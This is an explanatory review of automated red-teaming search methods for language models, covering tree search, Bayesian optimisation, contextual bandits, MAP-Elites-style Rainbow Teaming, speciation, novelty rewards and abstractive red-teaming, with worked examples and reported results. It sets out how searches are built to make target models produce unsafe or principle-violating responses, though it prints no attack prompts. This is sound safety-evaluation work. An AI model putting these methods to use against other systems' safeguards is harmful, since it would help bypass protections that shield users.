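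The search begins with questions from an existing benchmark that the target model got wrong. It stores each new question under the one that led to it, which produces a branching tree for each kind of step. To decide where to go next, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which favours branches that have done well but keeps returning to neglected ones. It gives each question $v$ under a parent $u$ an *upper confidence bound*:

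$$\mathrm{UCB}(v) = \frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

$N(v)$ is the number of new questions the search has generated through $v$, and $E(v)$ is how many of those failed. The first term is therefore the branch's failure rate so far. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the search uses the branch more, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The search follows the branch with the highest total.

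Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and a parent with 45 visits has two branches. Branch A has produced 20 failures in 40 tries, and branch B has produced 1 in 5:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(A) = \frac{20}{40} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 45}{40}} \approx 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81$$

$$\mathrm{UCB}(B) = \frac{1}{5} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 45}{5}} \approx 0.20 + 0.87 = 1.07$$

The search picks B, even though A has failed more often, because B's failure rate is still uncertain after only five tries. If the next four questions from B all pass, B's score falls to 0.77 and the search returns to A, whose score is now 0.81. With $\beta = 0.5$, the search would have picked A first, with a score of 0.65 against 0.64 for B.

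ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer. The language model that writes them can search the web or run Python code to establish the answer, and a judge (GPT-5.2) compares the target model's response with that answer. Five people found that 93.6% of the questions they checked were answerable and 93.6% of the reference answers were correct. The judge's verdicts matched theirs in every case.

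A wrong reference answer turns a correct response into a false failure, which matters more for stronger models. GPT-5.2 failed on 29% of ProbeLLM's questions. If 6.4% of the reference answers were wrong and GPT-5.2 answered those questions correctly, about a fifth of its recorded failures would be false.

### From failures to failure modes

After the search, ProbeLLM sorts the failures into groups. A language model describes what went wrong in each response, and ProbeLLM embeds this description together with the question. Questions on different topics can then end up close together if they led to the same error. For example, the description "ignores the negation" would bring the earlier questions about rivers and metals closer together.

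A clustering algorithm then looks for dense groups of failures and leaves out those that don't fit into any. A language model describes each group based on a few typical failures and some from the group's edge. Each failure from the edge comes with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly.

The correct answers show the limits of a failure mode. Suppose a group consists of wrong drug doses, and its typical failures all involve converting milligrams to micrograms. Given only these failures, a language model might describe the failure mode as "gets drug doses wrong". If the tested model correctly answered a similar question that needed no conversion, "confuses units" is the better description.

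In the human check, people shown four failures from one group and one from another picked out the odd one 93% of the time. The groups were therefore fairly coherent, though for the five models reported, 32% to 51% of failures didn't belong to any group.

ProbeLLM chooses its next question without using the error descriptions. When it looks for a new topic, it uses embeddings of the questions alone, because nobody can describe an error before the target model makes it. The search can therefore still treat the river and metal questions as unrelated while it runs.

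### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, generating 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The share of questions that the models failed ranged from 31% to 90%. ProbeLLM and the original benchmarks produced similar numbers of grouped failures, but ProbeLLM's fell into more groups. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's failures fell into 10 groups instead of 4, and Llama-3.1-8B's into 19 instead of 4.

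On Llama-3.1-8B, ProbeLLM produced failure rates of 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier automated search for weaknesses. The comparison is rough because the two methods used different procedures and numbers of runs.

The ablations support some parts of the design. Questions deeper in the tree failed more often on four of the five benchmarks. This could happen because failures cluster and the search goes deeper where it has already found them, or because repeated rewriting made the questions harder. The balance between Macro and Micro steps had no consistent relationship with the failure rate. The failure groups were reasonably stable when the team changed the clustering settings.

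All four target models failed more often when Llama-3.3-70B wrote the questions than when Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stronger model, wrote them. The paper presents this as a sign that the search works with different generators. But a weaker generator may write more faulty questions or wrong answers, which would also raise the failure rate.

The ablations don't compare the upper-confidence rule with choosing branches at random, so the results show that the whole system finds many failures, but not how much of that is due to the way it chooses where to search. The paper's mathematical proof doesn't establish this either. It shows that enough Micro steps will almost certainly find a second failure near the first, assuming that every variant near a failure has at least some minimum chance of failing. If that chance is 40%, as in the toy neighbourhoods, five variants find another failure 92% of the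 time, but at 2% they do so less than 10% of the time.

### Predicting scores with Bayesian optimisation

Another approach is to use all the results so far, passes as well as failures, to predict how every untested prompt would do. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for each point and measures the uncertainty of that prediction. Here the points were embeddings, and the value was the judge's score, which ran from −1 to 1, with scores above 0 counted as failures. The uncertainty is low for prompts close to tested ones and grows with distance from them.

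The search then ranks untested prompts by *expected improvement*:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x) - f^{+},\, 0)\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the unknown score of prompt $x$, and $f^{+}$ is a reference value, normally the best score so far. A prompt can rank highly because its predicted score is high or because its score is uncertain enough that it might be high.

Expected improvement usually uses the highest score so far as its reference value, which is a poor choice when the goal is to find many failures. Suppose that score is 0.6. Prompt A, near a known failure, has a predicted score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Prompt B, far from anything tested, has a predicted score of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A is almost certain to cause a failure, but it probably won't score above 0.6, so its expected improvement is only 0.0004. B's expected improvement is 0.06, so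 the search would choose B.

Lee and colleagues therefore counted every earlier score above 0 as 0. With the reference value at 0, A's expected improvement is 0.50 and B's is 0.32, so the search chooses A. They also penalized candidates that shared words and phrases with failures already found, to stop the search from collecting near-copies.

They tested the method on BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot now of only historical interest, with a budget of 20,000 queries. The table gives the percentage of queries that the judge marked as failures. Besides random choice, it includes a simple alternative that doesn't learn from the target model. This method uses a classifier to rate the prompts themselves and sends the most offensive ones first.

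| Pool of prompts | Random | Gaussian process | Most offensive first | Gaussian process with offensiveness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Bloom (1 million) | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Written by OPT-66B (500,000) | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 |
| ConvAI2 (116,000) | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Empathetic Dialogues (63,000) | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue (63,000) | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 |

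The Gaussian process beat random choice in every pool, by factors of about 2 to 13. Some of the smaller percentages are low partly because the pools contain few failures. If 1.1% of ConvAI2's prompts fail, it contains only about 1,300 failures, so even a perfect search couldn't have scored above 6.4%. The Gaussian process found about two thirds of those failures while testing about a sixth of the pool.

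Yet sorting the prompts by offensiveness did better than the Gaussian process in three of the five pools. This was partly because the judge scored the prompt and reply together, so an offensive prompt could push a harmless reply towards a failing score. The team also ran a test that excluded prompts the classifier rated as offensive. In the Bloom pool, the Gaussian process with the offensiveness rating still reached 6.4%, compared with 0.6% for random choice and 3.1% for sorting. In ConvAI2, it did no better than sorting. Learning from earlier results helps, but comparing it only with random choice can exaggerate its importance.

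### Choosing with a contextual bandit

A Gaussian process slows down as results accumulate, because its computation grows with the cube of the number of results. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network instead. Its search builds each test by pairing a request from one public list of about 50,500 with a way of presenting it from another of about 13,300. There are more than 600 million possible pairs, far too many to score.

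The selection rule is a *contextual bandit*, a method for repeatedly choosing between options with unknown rewards, using a description of each. In each round, the search draws 500 pairs at random and describes each pair by the embeddings of its two parts, with each embedding reduced to 10 numbers. The network, with only 2,201 adjustable weights, predicts each pair's reward and gives an uncertainty for the prediction. After the judge has marked the response, the search updates the network and excludes the pair from later rounds if it succeeded.

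The search chooses from the 500 pairs by *Thompson sampling*. For each pair, it draws a random number from a bell curve centred on the predicted reward, whose width depends on the uncertainty, and it tests the pair with the highest number. Between the two prompts from the previous example, the search would pick A (0.5, standard deviation 0.05) about 72% of the time and B (0.2, standard deviation 0.5) about 28%. It therefore mostly tests pairs with high predicted rewards but regularly tries uncertain ones. A setting controls this balance by widening or narrowing all the curves.

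In one experiment on Mistral-7B, the team compared embeddings from SBERT, a model trained to place similar meanings close together, with embeddings from BERT, which lacks that training. The bandit learned faster and reached a higher success rate with SBERT. This is fairly direct evidence that organising by meaning helps the search, although it comes from one target model and one setting.

The bandit's training also carried over to other models. The version with narrow curves, trained only on Llama-3-70B, succeeded in 55.5% of tests on Mistral-7B, almost as often as one trained on Mistral-7B itself (56.7%). When trained on Mistral-7B and tested on Llama-3-70B, it succeeded in 25.4% of tests, compared with 45.0% for a bandit trained on Llama-3-70B and 8.8% for random choice. Results from an older model could therefore provide starting points for a search and shorten the long random phase that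 takes up most of the search in the toy example.

The main comparison ran for 10,000 tests on each of three target models. The table gives the number of failures, with the number of different requests among them in brackets. The "exploring" bandit used wide curves and the "exploiting" one used narrow curves.

| Target model | Random | Exploring bandit | Exploiting bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
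| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reported that the method more than doubled the success rate of random choice, but only the exploiting bandit did so. The exploring bandit raised the rate by 35% to 77%.

All of these counts rely on an automatic judge, Llama Guard 2. The exploiting bandit would be more likely than the exploring one to repeat tests that the judge had wrongly flagged.

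Even if every flag was right, the number of failures is a misleading measure of how much the search discovered. On Llama-3-70B, the exploiting bandit found five times as many failures as random choice, but they covered only 22% more distinct requests because it returned to each successful request about four times on average. The exploring bandit found about a third as many failures as the exploiting one, but they covered 26% more distinct requests.

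## Searching for many different failures

Local search finds the failures around a known one but doesn't help reach the next cluster. Maximising severity can make this worse. Suppose the judge gives failures in one toy cluster a severity of 0.9 and those in the other four clusters 0.6. A search that always builds on its highest-scoring prompt will stay in the 0.9 cluster once it gets there, because everything outside scores lower.

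Training a model to write the prompts leads to the same problem. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, explain that a generator trained by reinforcement learning gets the full reward each time it repeats a successful prompt, and nothing extra for a new one. Each repeat makes the prompt more likely, until the generator produces little else. This is probably why the word "invisible" appeared in 78% of the questions from Perez and colleagues' generator.

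One remedy is to return to random queries after each cluster, but this is slow. In the toy pool, the last cluster accounts for 5,000 of the 11,400 random queries needed to reach all five. A smaller cluster with only 2 failures would take 50,000 random queries on average.

Spreading the queries evenly over a map doesn't solve this. Suppose the toy pool is divided into 100 cells of 1,000 prompts, with each cluster in its own cell. If the search picks a random cell and then a random prompt from it, its chance of hitting the last cluster is $\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{20}{1{,}000}$, or 1 in 5,000, the same as before. Skipping the four cells where it has already found failures reduces the expected number of queries only to 4,800. To do much better, the search has to use what it has already found, for example by adapting a prompt that failed in one cell so that it fails in another.

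### MAP-Elites

*Quality-diversity search* methods collect many solutions that are each good and differ from one another. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites. In robot design, for example, MAP-Elites looks for the fastest robot of each combination of height and weight, rather than the single fastest robot.

Applied to prompts, the algorithm needs a score for severity and a few descriptors, each divided into ranges or classes. The archive has one cell for each combination. After filling some cells with starting prompts, the search repeats five steps:

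1. Choose a prompt from the archive at random as the parent.
2. Change it to make a new prompt.
3. Measure the new prompt's descriptors to find its cell.
4. Send it to the target model and score the response.
5. Keep the new prompt if its cell is empty or holds a milder failure. Otherwise discard it.

For example, a 3 × 3 archive of quiz questions might have two descriptors, topic (rivers, metals or birds) and length (short, medium or long). A question's score is the share of ten runs in which the target model answers it wrongly. The archive starts with one short question about rivers, with a score of 0.3.

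| Update | Parent | Cell of new question | New score | Score already in cell | Result | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rivers, short | Rivers, medium | 0.2 | Empty | Keep | 0.5 |
| 2 | Rivers, medium | Metals, medium | 0.6 | Empty | Keep | 1.1 |
| 3 | Metals, medium | Rivers, medium | 0.5 | 0.2 | Replace | 1.4 |
| 4 | Rivers, medium | Rivers, short | 0.1 | 0.3 | Discard | 1.4 |

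In the first update, the model failed on the new question less often than on its parent, so a search that kept only its best result would have discarded it. MAP-Elites kept it because its cell was empty, and the next update turned it into the worst failure in the archive. Mouret and Clune describe this as a main advantage of the method, because the easiest way to fill one cell may be to change a solution from a distant cell. Such intermediate solutions are called *stepping stones*.

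Six of the nine cells are still empty, and the archive does not show why. Mouret and Clune list two possible reasons for an empty cell. Either no solution has that combination of descriptors, or one exists and the search has failed to find it.

### The quality-diversity score

The last column of the table is the *quality-diversity score*, the sum of the scores in all filled cells:

$$\mathrm{QD} = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{filled cells}} s_c$$

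Here $s_c$ is the score of the prompt in cell $c$. At the end of the example, the total is $0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.4$. The total goes up when the search fills a new cell or finds a worse failure for a cell that is already filled. Scores can't be negative, because otherwise filling a cell could lower the total.

The total doesn't show how scores are distributed across cells. Seven cells with scores of 0.2 also add up to 1.4, as do two cells with scores of 0.7, but a developer would probably react very differently to the two archives. It therefore helps to report the number of filled cells and their average score too. Totals are comparable only between archives with the same cells, because a finer grid has more cells to add up. The score also doesn't measure how similar the prompts in different cells are, so an archive with the same trick in every cell can get the maximum score.

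### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first well-known use of MAP-Elites to find failures in language models. Its main archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten ways of phrasing a request. It also changed the basic algorithm in several ways.

The search picks the cell first, favouring cells whose current prompts have low scores. A language model then rewrites a parent prompt to fit that cell, once for each descriptor. This removes the need for a classifier to place new prompts and stops the rewriting model from leaving out whole categories. The drawback is that the search places each prompt in the cell it was written for without measuring whether it belongs there.

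To choose between an old prompt and a new one, the search uses a judge model instead of a numerical score. The judge compares the target model's responses to the two prompts, and the search keeps the prompt whose response is more harmful. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that a score with a fixed maximum stops being useful once prompts reach it, whereas a judge can still pick the worse of two bad responses.

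After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive produced unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, according to GPT-4. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98%. These models are now old, and the percentages depend on the judge. In a separate test on cybersecurity requests, an automatic judge marked every prompt in the archives as successful, while human experts marked 80% to 94% as successful.

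Two ablations support the idea of stepping stones. One version wrote every prompt from scratch, and another only rewrote prompts within their own cells. Both had lower success rates than the full method on Llama 2-chat 7B.

The team got a similar result with trivia questions, where the archive's axes were topic, question word and length. The full search filled 97% of the cells, with an average score of 0.91. A version that wrote each question from scratch filled 90%, with an average of 0.79, and its questions overlapped more in wording. The cells it missed were mainly for short questions.

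Samvelyan and colleagues then retrained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives. On prompts from three other archives, built against the original model, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the team ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. The retrained model would have looked far safer if it had been tested only on old prompts, even ones left out of the retraining.

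### Evolving descriptions instead of text

Rainbow Teaming rewrites the text of a prompt, so a change can have unintended side effects. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) instead applies MAP-Elites to short descriptions of prompts. Each description names a strategy, a text format and a few other parts, and fixed templates turn it into a prompt. A change to the description always produces a well-formed prompt, and a tester can see what changed.

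The archive had one cell for each combination of six strategies, six formats and six ranges of length, or 216 cells. The search ran for up to 30 generations of 30 descriptions each. It filled only 36 cells and stopped filling new ones at around generation 20. Mitra takes this as a sign that the budget was large enough for such a small space.

That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the other 180 cells stayed empty. There are 36 combinations of strategy and format, the same as the number of filled cells. If the templates largely determine a prompt's length, each combination may be able to reach only one of its six length ranges. In that case, most of the empty cells were impossible to fill, even with more generations.

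The scoring was also coarse. A program looked for typical refusal phrases and sorted the responses into a few bands (the paper lists three in one place and four in another). It was wrong on about 12% of the 50 responses checked by hand. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target, every strategy got the same middle score of 0.4. A new prompt could therefore fill an empty cell but couldn't improve on one that already had that score, and the search had no basis for choosing which prompts to build on.

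All the prompts make the same generic harmful request, so the ones in the archive differ only in how they make it. A model that fails in five cells hasn't necessarily failed on five kinds of harm.

### Groups without a fixed grid

Another approach is *speciation*, in which an evolutionary algorithm groups prompts by their similarity to one another and chooses parents mainly from within a group, just as biological species mostly breed among themselves. A group with moderate scores can then keep developing even when another group scores higher.

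*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared two ways of measuring how different two prompts are. The first used embeddings. The second used a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and counted two prompts as close only if each implied the other. In principle, the second should separate the earlier "withhold" and "administer" instructions, which the embedding placed close together.

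They combined each measure with two ways of forming groups. *Leader-follower* grouping compares a prompt with the highest-scoring member of each group. *Density-based* grouping connects prompts through chains of close neighbours, so two prompts with little in common can end up in the same group.

Shelar and Desell first tried the four combinations of measure and grouping method on 3,139 prompts from earlier runs. With embeddings, density-based grouping produced 167 groups, and only 1.7% of the grouped prompts were off-topic for their group. With the implication measure, it produced 10 groups, one of which held 96% of the grouped prompts, and 80.6% were off-topic. A few doubtful links between topics were enough to join them into one chain. Leader-follower grouping avoided most of this chaining, and only 6.6% were off-topic with the implication measure and 0.14% with embeddings.

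They then ran each combination ten times on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, with 2,000 prompts per run. The table gives medians over the ten runs. The score is the average for the 50 highest-scoring prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure and grouping | Groups at the end | Score of top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, leader-follower | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embedding, density-based | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, leader-follower | 60.5 | 0.63 |
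| Implication, density-based | 2 | 0.80 |
| No groups | – | 0.60 |

Density-based grouping scored higher, but the results varied so much between runs that the 95% intervals for its advantage included zero. The paper therefore doesn't establish which grouping method is better. Speciation also didn't stop the search from narrowing. The top 50 prompts became more alike as the search went on in every version, and neither grouping method consistently slowed this.

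Versions with more groups didn't reliably have more varied top prompts, and the version with only two groups tied for the highest score. Two searches with the same score differed more clearly in how many topics their prompts scoring above 0.9 covered. With embeddings and density-based grouping, the 21 groups at that level covered 20 topics. With the implication measure, 70 ungrouped prompts covered only seven topics, and 34 of those prompts came from a single starting prompt.

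### Paying for novelty

A search can use a *novelty reward* instead of an archive's cells to encourage variety. The reward gives a failing prompt a higher score if it is unlike earlier ones. Hong and colleagues used this to train a prompt generator, in a method they call curiosity-driven red teaming. They kept the usual reward for toxic responses and added one for using different words and phrases from earlier prompts and another for having a different meaning. They also rewarded the generator for being less predictable.

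If the search has already produced $t$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the reward for a new meaning is

$$B(x) = -\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \cos(x, x_i)$$

where the cosine similarity is between the prompts' embeddings. The more a prompt resembles the history, the lower its reward. (Hong and colleagues' own formula adds up the similarities without dividing by $t$, but later work on the method describes the reward as an average.)

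The prompts were more varied than those from earlier reinforcement-learning methods and caused toxic responses at least as often. Making the generator more random, for instance by raising its sampling temperature, also increased variety, but by less, because random sampling doesn't keep track of past prompts to avoid repeating them. Rewarding variety in the target model's responses wasn't enough either, since the generator could earn that reward with prompts it had already used.

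In a test on Llama 2-chat 7B, the method found 196 prompts whose responses the classifier labeled toxic. One response in the paper, rated 85% likely to be toxic, was that a child can't do anything for a parent. Another, rated 51%, was that college football isn't a real activity. These responses are wrong and rather strange, but hardly toxic. A novelty reward pushes the search toward new errors by the classifier as well as new failures by the target model.

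The reward also needs careful weighting. If novelty counts for too much, the generator can earn a high reward by writing unusual prompts that cause no failure. Hong and colleagues used the same weights throughout but warn that the right ones may depend on the model or task.

### Why the reward fades, and a remedy

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, identified a problem with averaging over the whole history. Suppose that a prompt has an average similarity of $\bar{s}$ to the $t$ prompts before it, and that the generator then produces an exact copy. The copy is just as similar to those $t$ prompts, and its similarity to the original is 1. Its average similarity is therefore $(t\bar{s} + 1)/(t + 1)$, and its novelty reward is lower than the original's by only

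$$\frac{t\bar{s} + 1}{t + 1} - \bar{s} = \frac{1 - \bar{s}}{t + 1}$$

With $\bar{s} = 0.2$, the copy loses 0.08 if there were 9 earlier prompts, but only 0.00008 if there were 9,999. In a history of 10,000 prompts, the generator would need to add 10,000 copies to raise the average similarity from 0.2 to 0.6. Once it has found an unusual prompt that causes failures, it can repeat that prompt with almost no penalty.

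Zhao and colleagues address this by comparing a new prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. The first copy counts for one sixteenth of the average, however long the history is. After 16 copies, all the nearest neighbours are copies and the novelty reward is at its minimum. The generator then has to produce different prompts to get a higher reward.

The DiveR-CT method also replaces the goal of maximising severity with a requirement that the judge's average score stay above a threshold. Training automatically adjusts the weight given to severity. Once the requirement is met, a more severe response brings no extra reward, so the generator can pursue variety.

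The table compares DiveR-CT with plain reinforcement learning and curiosity-driven red teaming on a small model based on GPT-2. Each result is the average of three runs. The distance column gives the average cosine distance between successful prompts. The last column gives the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct items a set contains, apparently as a share of the 1,000 prompts sampled.

| Method | Success rate | Average distance | Vendi score |
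|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.885 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity-driven, high success | 0.868 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 0.869 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity-driven, medium success | 0.692 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 0.686 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity-driven, low success | 0.444 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

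If the Vendi scores are shares of the total number of prompts, 1,000 prompts from plain reinforcement learning included about 10 different prompts, compared with 76 for the curiosity-driven method and 110 for DiveR-CT at similar success rates. Rewarding novelty at all accounted for most of the increase, and DiveR-CT added a smaller but consistent gain.

It's less certain how much of that gain comes from the 16 neighbours. When DiveR-CT used the whole history instead, its Vendi score fell only from 0.123 to 0.117, which is within the variation between runs. The average distance rose from 0.391 to 0.411, as expected when the search optimises that quantity directly. Adding the 16 neighbours to the curiosity-driven method had a larger effect, raising the Vendi score from 0.083 to 0.102 at a broadly similar success rate. The mathematical argument for the remedy is convincing, but the experiments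 suggest that the severity threshold matters at least as much.

The threshold also seems to limit how much the search exploits the judge's errors. Zhao and colleagues rescored the prompts with a second classifier that was not used in training. Plain reinforcement learning looked much less successful under the new classifier, while DiveR-CT kept more of its success than the other methods.

### Variety along chosen axes

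All of these methods use a measure of variety that somebody chose, and that measure may have little to do with why the model fails. For the model that overlooks the word "not", an archive organized by topic and length could have a failure in all nine cells, all with that one cause. An archive can also discard a failure with a different cause. If a model gets drug doses wrong both by confusing units and by following outdated guidelines, and both kinds of failure belong in the same cell, the archive keeps only the worse one.

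Some evidence suggests that the first problem is common. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the best solutions in different cells tend to share many features and to come from one small part of the search space. Samvelyan and colleagues saw something similar with prompts. Their search normally discarded any new prompt whose wording was too close to its parent's. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the average overlap in wording nearly doubled (from 0.42 to 0.79) because the search reused effective prompts across cells. The archive had the same 100 cells either way. Since the filter compares a prompt only with its parent, it would miss near-copies that came from different parents.

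Choosing the axes in advance can be an advantage. A developer who has to check ten kinds of harm wants results for each, and a search that finds its own groups may not provide them. An archive is therefore useful for known concerns, though it doesn't help with problems that nobody thought to list.

Losing failures that share a cell is easier to fix. *RainbowPlus* (2025) lets each cell hold several prompts. It collected 10,418 different prompts against one target model, while an archive with 100 cells and one prompt per cell held 100, the most it could. The larger count doesn't show whether the extra prompts represent new failure modes.

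Adding another source of variety to the search can also help. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended RainbowPlus by having the language model rewrite prompts from the point of view of an invented person. With GPT-4o as the target, the success rate rose from 11% to as much as 28%, but in that best case variety in wording fell from 0.61 to 0.51. Automatically generated personas of ordinary users gave a higher variety of 0.67, but a success rate of only 15%. Adding personas changed what the search found, but didn't reliably make the results more varied.

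Novelty rewards and speciation don't need a grid, but they still depend on an embedding or another measure of similarity, and the choice of measure can greatly change the results. In Shelar and Desell's experiments, changing the measure turned 167 mostly coherent groups into 10 groups dominated by a single mixture of topics.

A better check is to judge variety by something the search didn't use. Shelar and Desell measured the variety of their top prompts with a different embedding model. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the variety was useful. They retrained copies of their target model to refuse the prompts from each method, then tried the copies on three public sets of harmful requests. The copies trained on DiveR-CT's prompts resisted best, followed by those trained on the curiosity-driven prompts and then those trained on prompts from plain reinforcement learning. The three test sets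 also reflect someone's choices, but the generators weren't rewarded for matching them.

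## Searching over kinds of request

A varied archive still consists of individual prompts, and users may never send any of them. Suppose a search adjusts one prompt until the target model fails on it every time, but changing a few words makes the failure disappear. The failure then matters only if a user types almost exactly that text. There are so many possible prompts that this could easily never happen, even in billions of requests.

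A category such as "questions in Chinese about family roles" covers many requests that users word differently. If the target model fails on a fair share of them, a developer can expect the failure to appear after release, even without knowing exactly what users will type.

### From a category to a number of failures

The expected number of failures from a category is

$$E = N \cdot s \cdot r$$

where $N$ is the number of requests the model receives, $s$ is the category's share of them and $r$ is the failure rate within the category. If a category makes up 0.01% of 10 million requests and the model fails on 20% of it, then

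$$E = 10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.2 = 200$$

A test set of 10,000 requests drawn at random from the same traffic would have an 82% chance of containing none of these failures.

A high failure rate doesn't necessarily mean many failures. A category with 5% of the traffic and a failure rate of only 0.1% would produce 500 failures, more than twice as many as the first category.

The expected number can't be the goal of a search either, because it never goes down when a category gets broader. Suppose the 0.01% category contains a narrower one with a tenth of its traffic and a failure rate of 50%. The narrower category produces only 50 of the 200 failures. By this measure the best category would be "any request", which contains every failure and from which the developer learns nothing. A useful category has a high failure rate and is broad enough that users will send requests that fit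 it.

### Abstractive red-teaming

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search directly for categories of request that lead a model to violate a *character specification*, a list of principles for how an assistant should behave. Their specification has 12 principles, taken from part of the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. One is that the assistant should not be sexist, and another is that it should not imply that it has a life history.

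A category in this method is a list of short sentences called *attributes*. One of the paper's examples is "The query asks about a red object. The query contains a spelling mistake", where "query" means a user's request. This category covers misspelt questions about the price of a fire engine and about sewing a Santa hat.

The search relies on four trained models. For the first two, the team collected 1.4 million opening messages from public chat logs and similar datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten attributes for each message, covering its content, style and format. The team divided each set of ten into categories of one, two, three and four attributes, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the results in two ways:

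- The *category generator* writes categories like those in the data.
- The *query generator* takes a category and writes a request that fits it.

The third is a *reward model*, which scores how badly a request and its response violate a given principle. To train it, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write good and bad responses to various requests, and GPT-4.1 Mini chose the worse of two examples. The reward model learned scores $r_a$ and $r_b$ whose difference predicts that choice:

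$$P(a \text{ is worse than } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

A score difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. Only differences matter, so a score of 0 doesn't separate passes from failures. Each principle has its own reward model, and scores for different principles aren't comparable.

The fourth is a *filter model*, which rates how openly a request asks for bad behaviour. If a request is too explicit, the search gives it the lowest possible score, whatever the response. Without the filter, a search can get high scores by finding that a model insults users who ask for insults.

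To score a category, the search generates 16 requests $x_i$, collects the target model's responses $y_i$ and takes the average:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} r(x_i, y_i)$$

This average isn't a failure rate. A category where half the responses score 6 and half score −2 averages 2, and so does one where every response scores 2. The expected-failures formula needs a separate yes-or-no test, which the team applied to a few of the categories it found.

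### Category-level reinforcement learning

The first of the paper's two algorithms trains the category generator to write higher-scoring categories:

1. The category generator writes 16 categories, in eight pairs.
2. For each category, the query generator writes several requests. The target model answers them, and the reward model scores the responses.
3. Each category's reward is the highest of its scores.
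4. The search compares the rewards within each pair. If they are 5 and 1, the first category gets +4 and the second −4.
5. The search changes the category generator's weights to make categories with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. It then returns to step 1.

Step 3 uses the highest score even though the final ranking uses the average. Rahn and colleagues found that training on the highest score led to categories with better averages.

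The query generator stays fixed, so the search can't learn one highly tuned wording. But the category generator can keep adding attributes until few wordings fit. Some of the best categories had ten or more attributes, and the requests became more alike late in a run. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which would have kept the categories closer to the chat logs. The team left out this penalty because it made training unstable.

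### Query-category iteration

The second algorithm doesn't train anything during the search. It keeps a pool of the five highest-scoring requests, together with their responses:

1. Draw 240 categories from the category generator and write one request for each. Score the target model's responses and put the top five in the pool.
2. Have Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe what the requests in the pool have in common, using five attributes. These form the current category.
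3. Write 240 new requests. Base 40 on new random categories, and 40 each on random selections of one, two, three, four and all five of the current attributes.
4. Score the responses, keep the top five from the old pool and the new requests, and return to step 2.

Step 3 helps to separate the attributes that cause the failure from those that merely accompany it. For example, the first five failures of the model that overlooks the word "not" might all be short questions about rivers. Some new requests will use only the attribute "contains a negation" and ask about metals or birds. Since the model fails on these too, they can enter the pool, and the next description may no longer mention rivers. An embedding that groups questions by topic would separate these failures, but a description can group them together if the model writing it identifies the negation.

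The pool settles quickly, and the result depends heavily on the first batch, so the team ran 15 searches in parallel and used the best category from any of them.

### What the searches found

Rahn and colleagues applied the method to seven target models from 2024 and 2025, three with open weights and four without. Their numerical comparison covers four of these. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all 12 principles, and Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1 Mini on four of them.

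The baseline draws random categories from the original category generator and keeps the best one. Rahn and colleagues compare this to simulating a deployment. Each method had a budget of 102,400 queries and ran three times. The table gives the average score of the best category for two of the models.

| Target model and principle violated | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
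|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, abuse | 0.38 | 9.80 | 6.55 |
| Llama, AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama, illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
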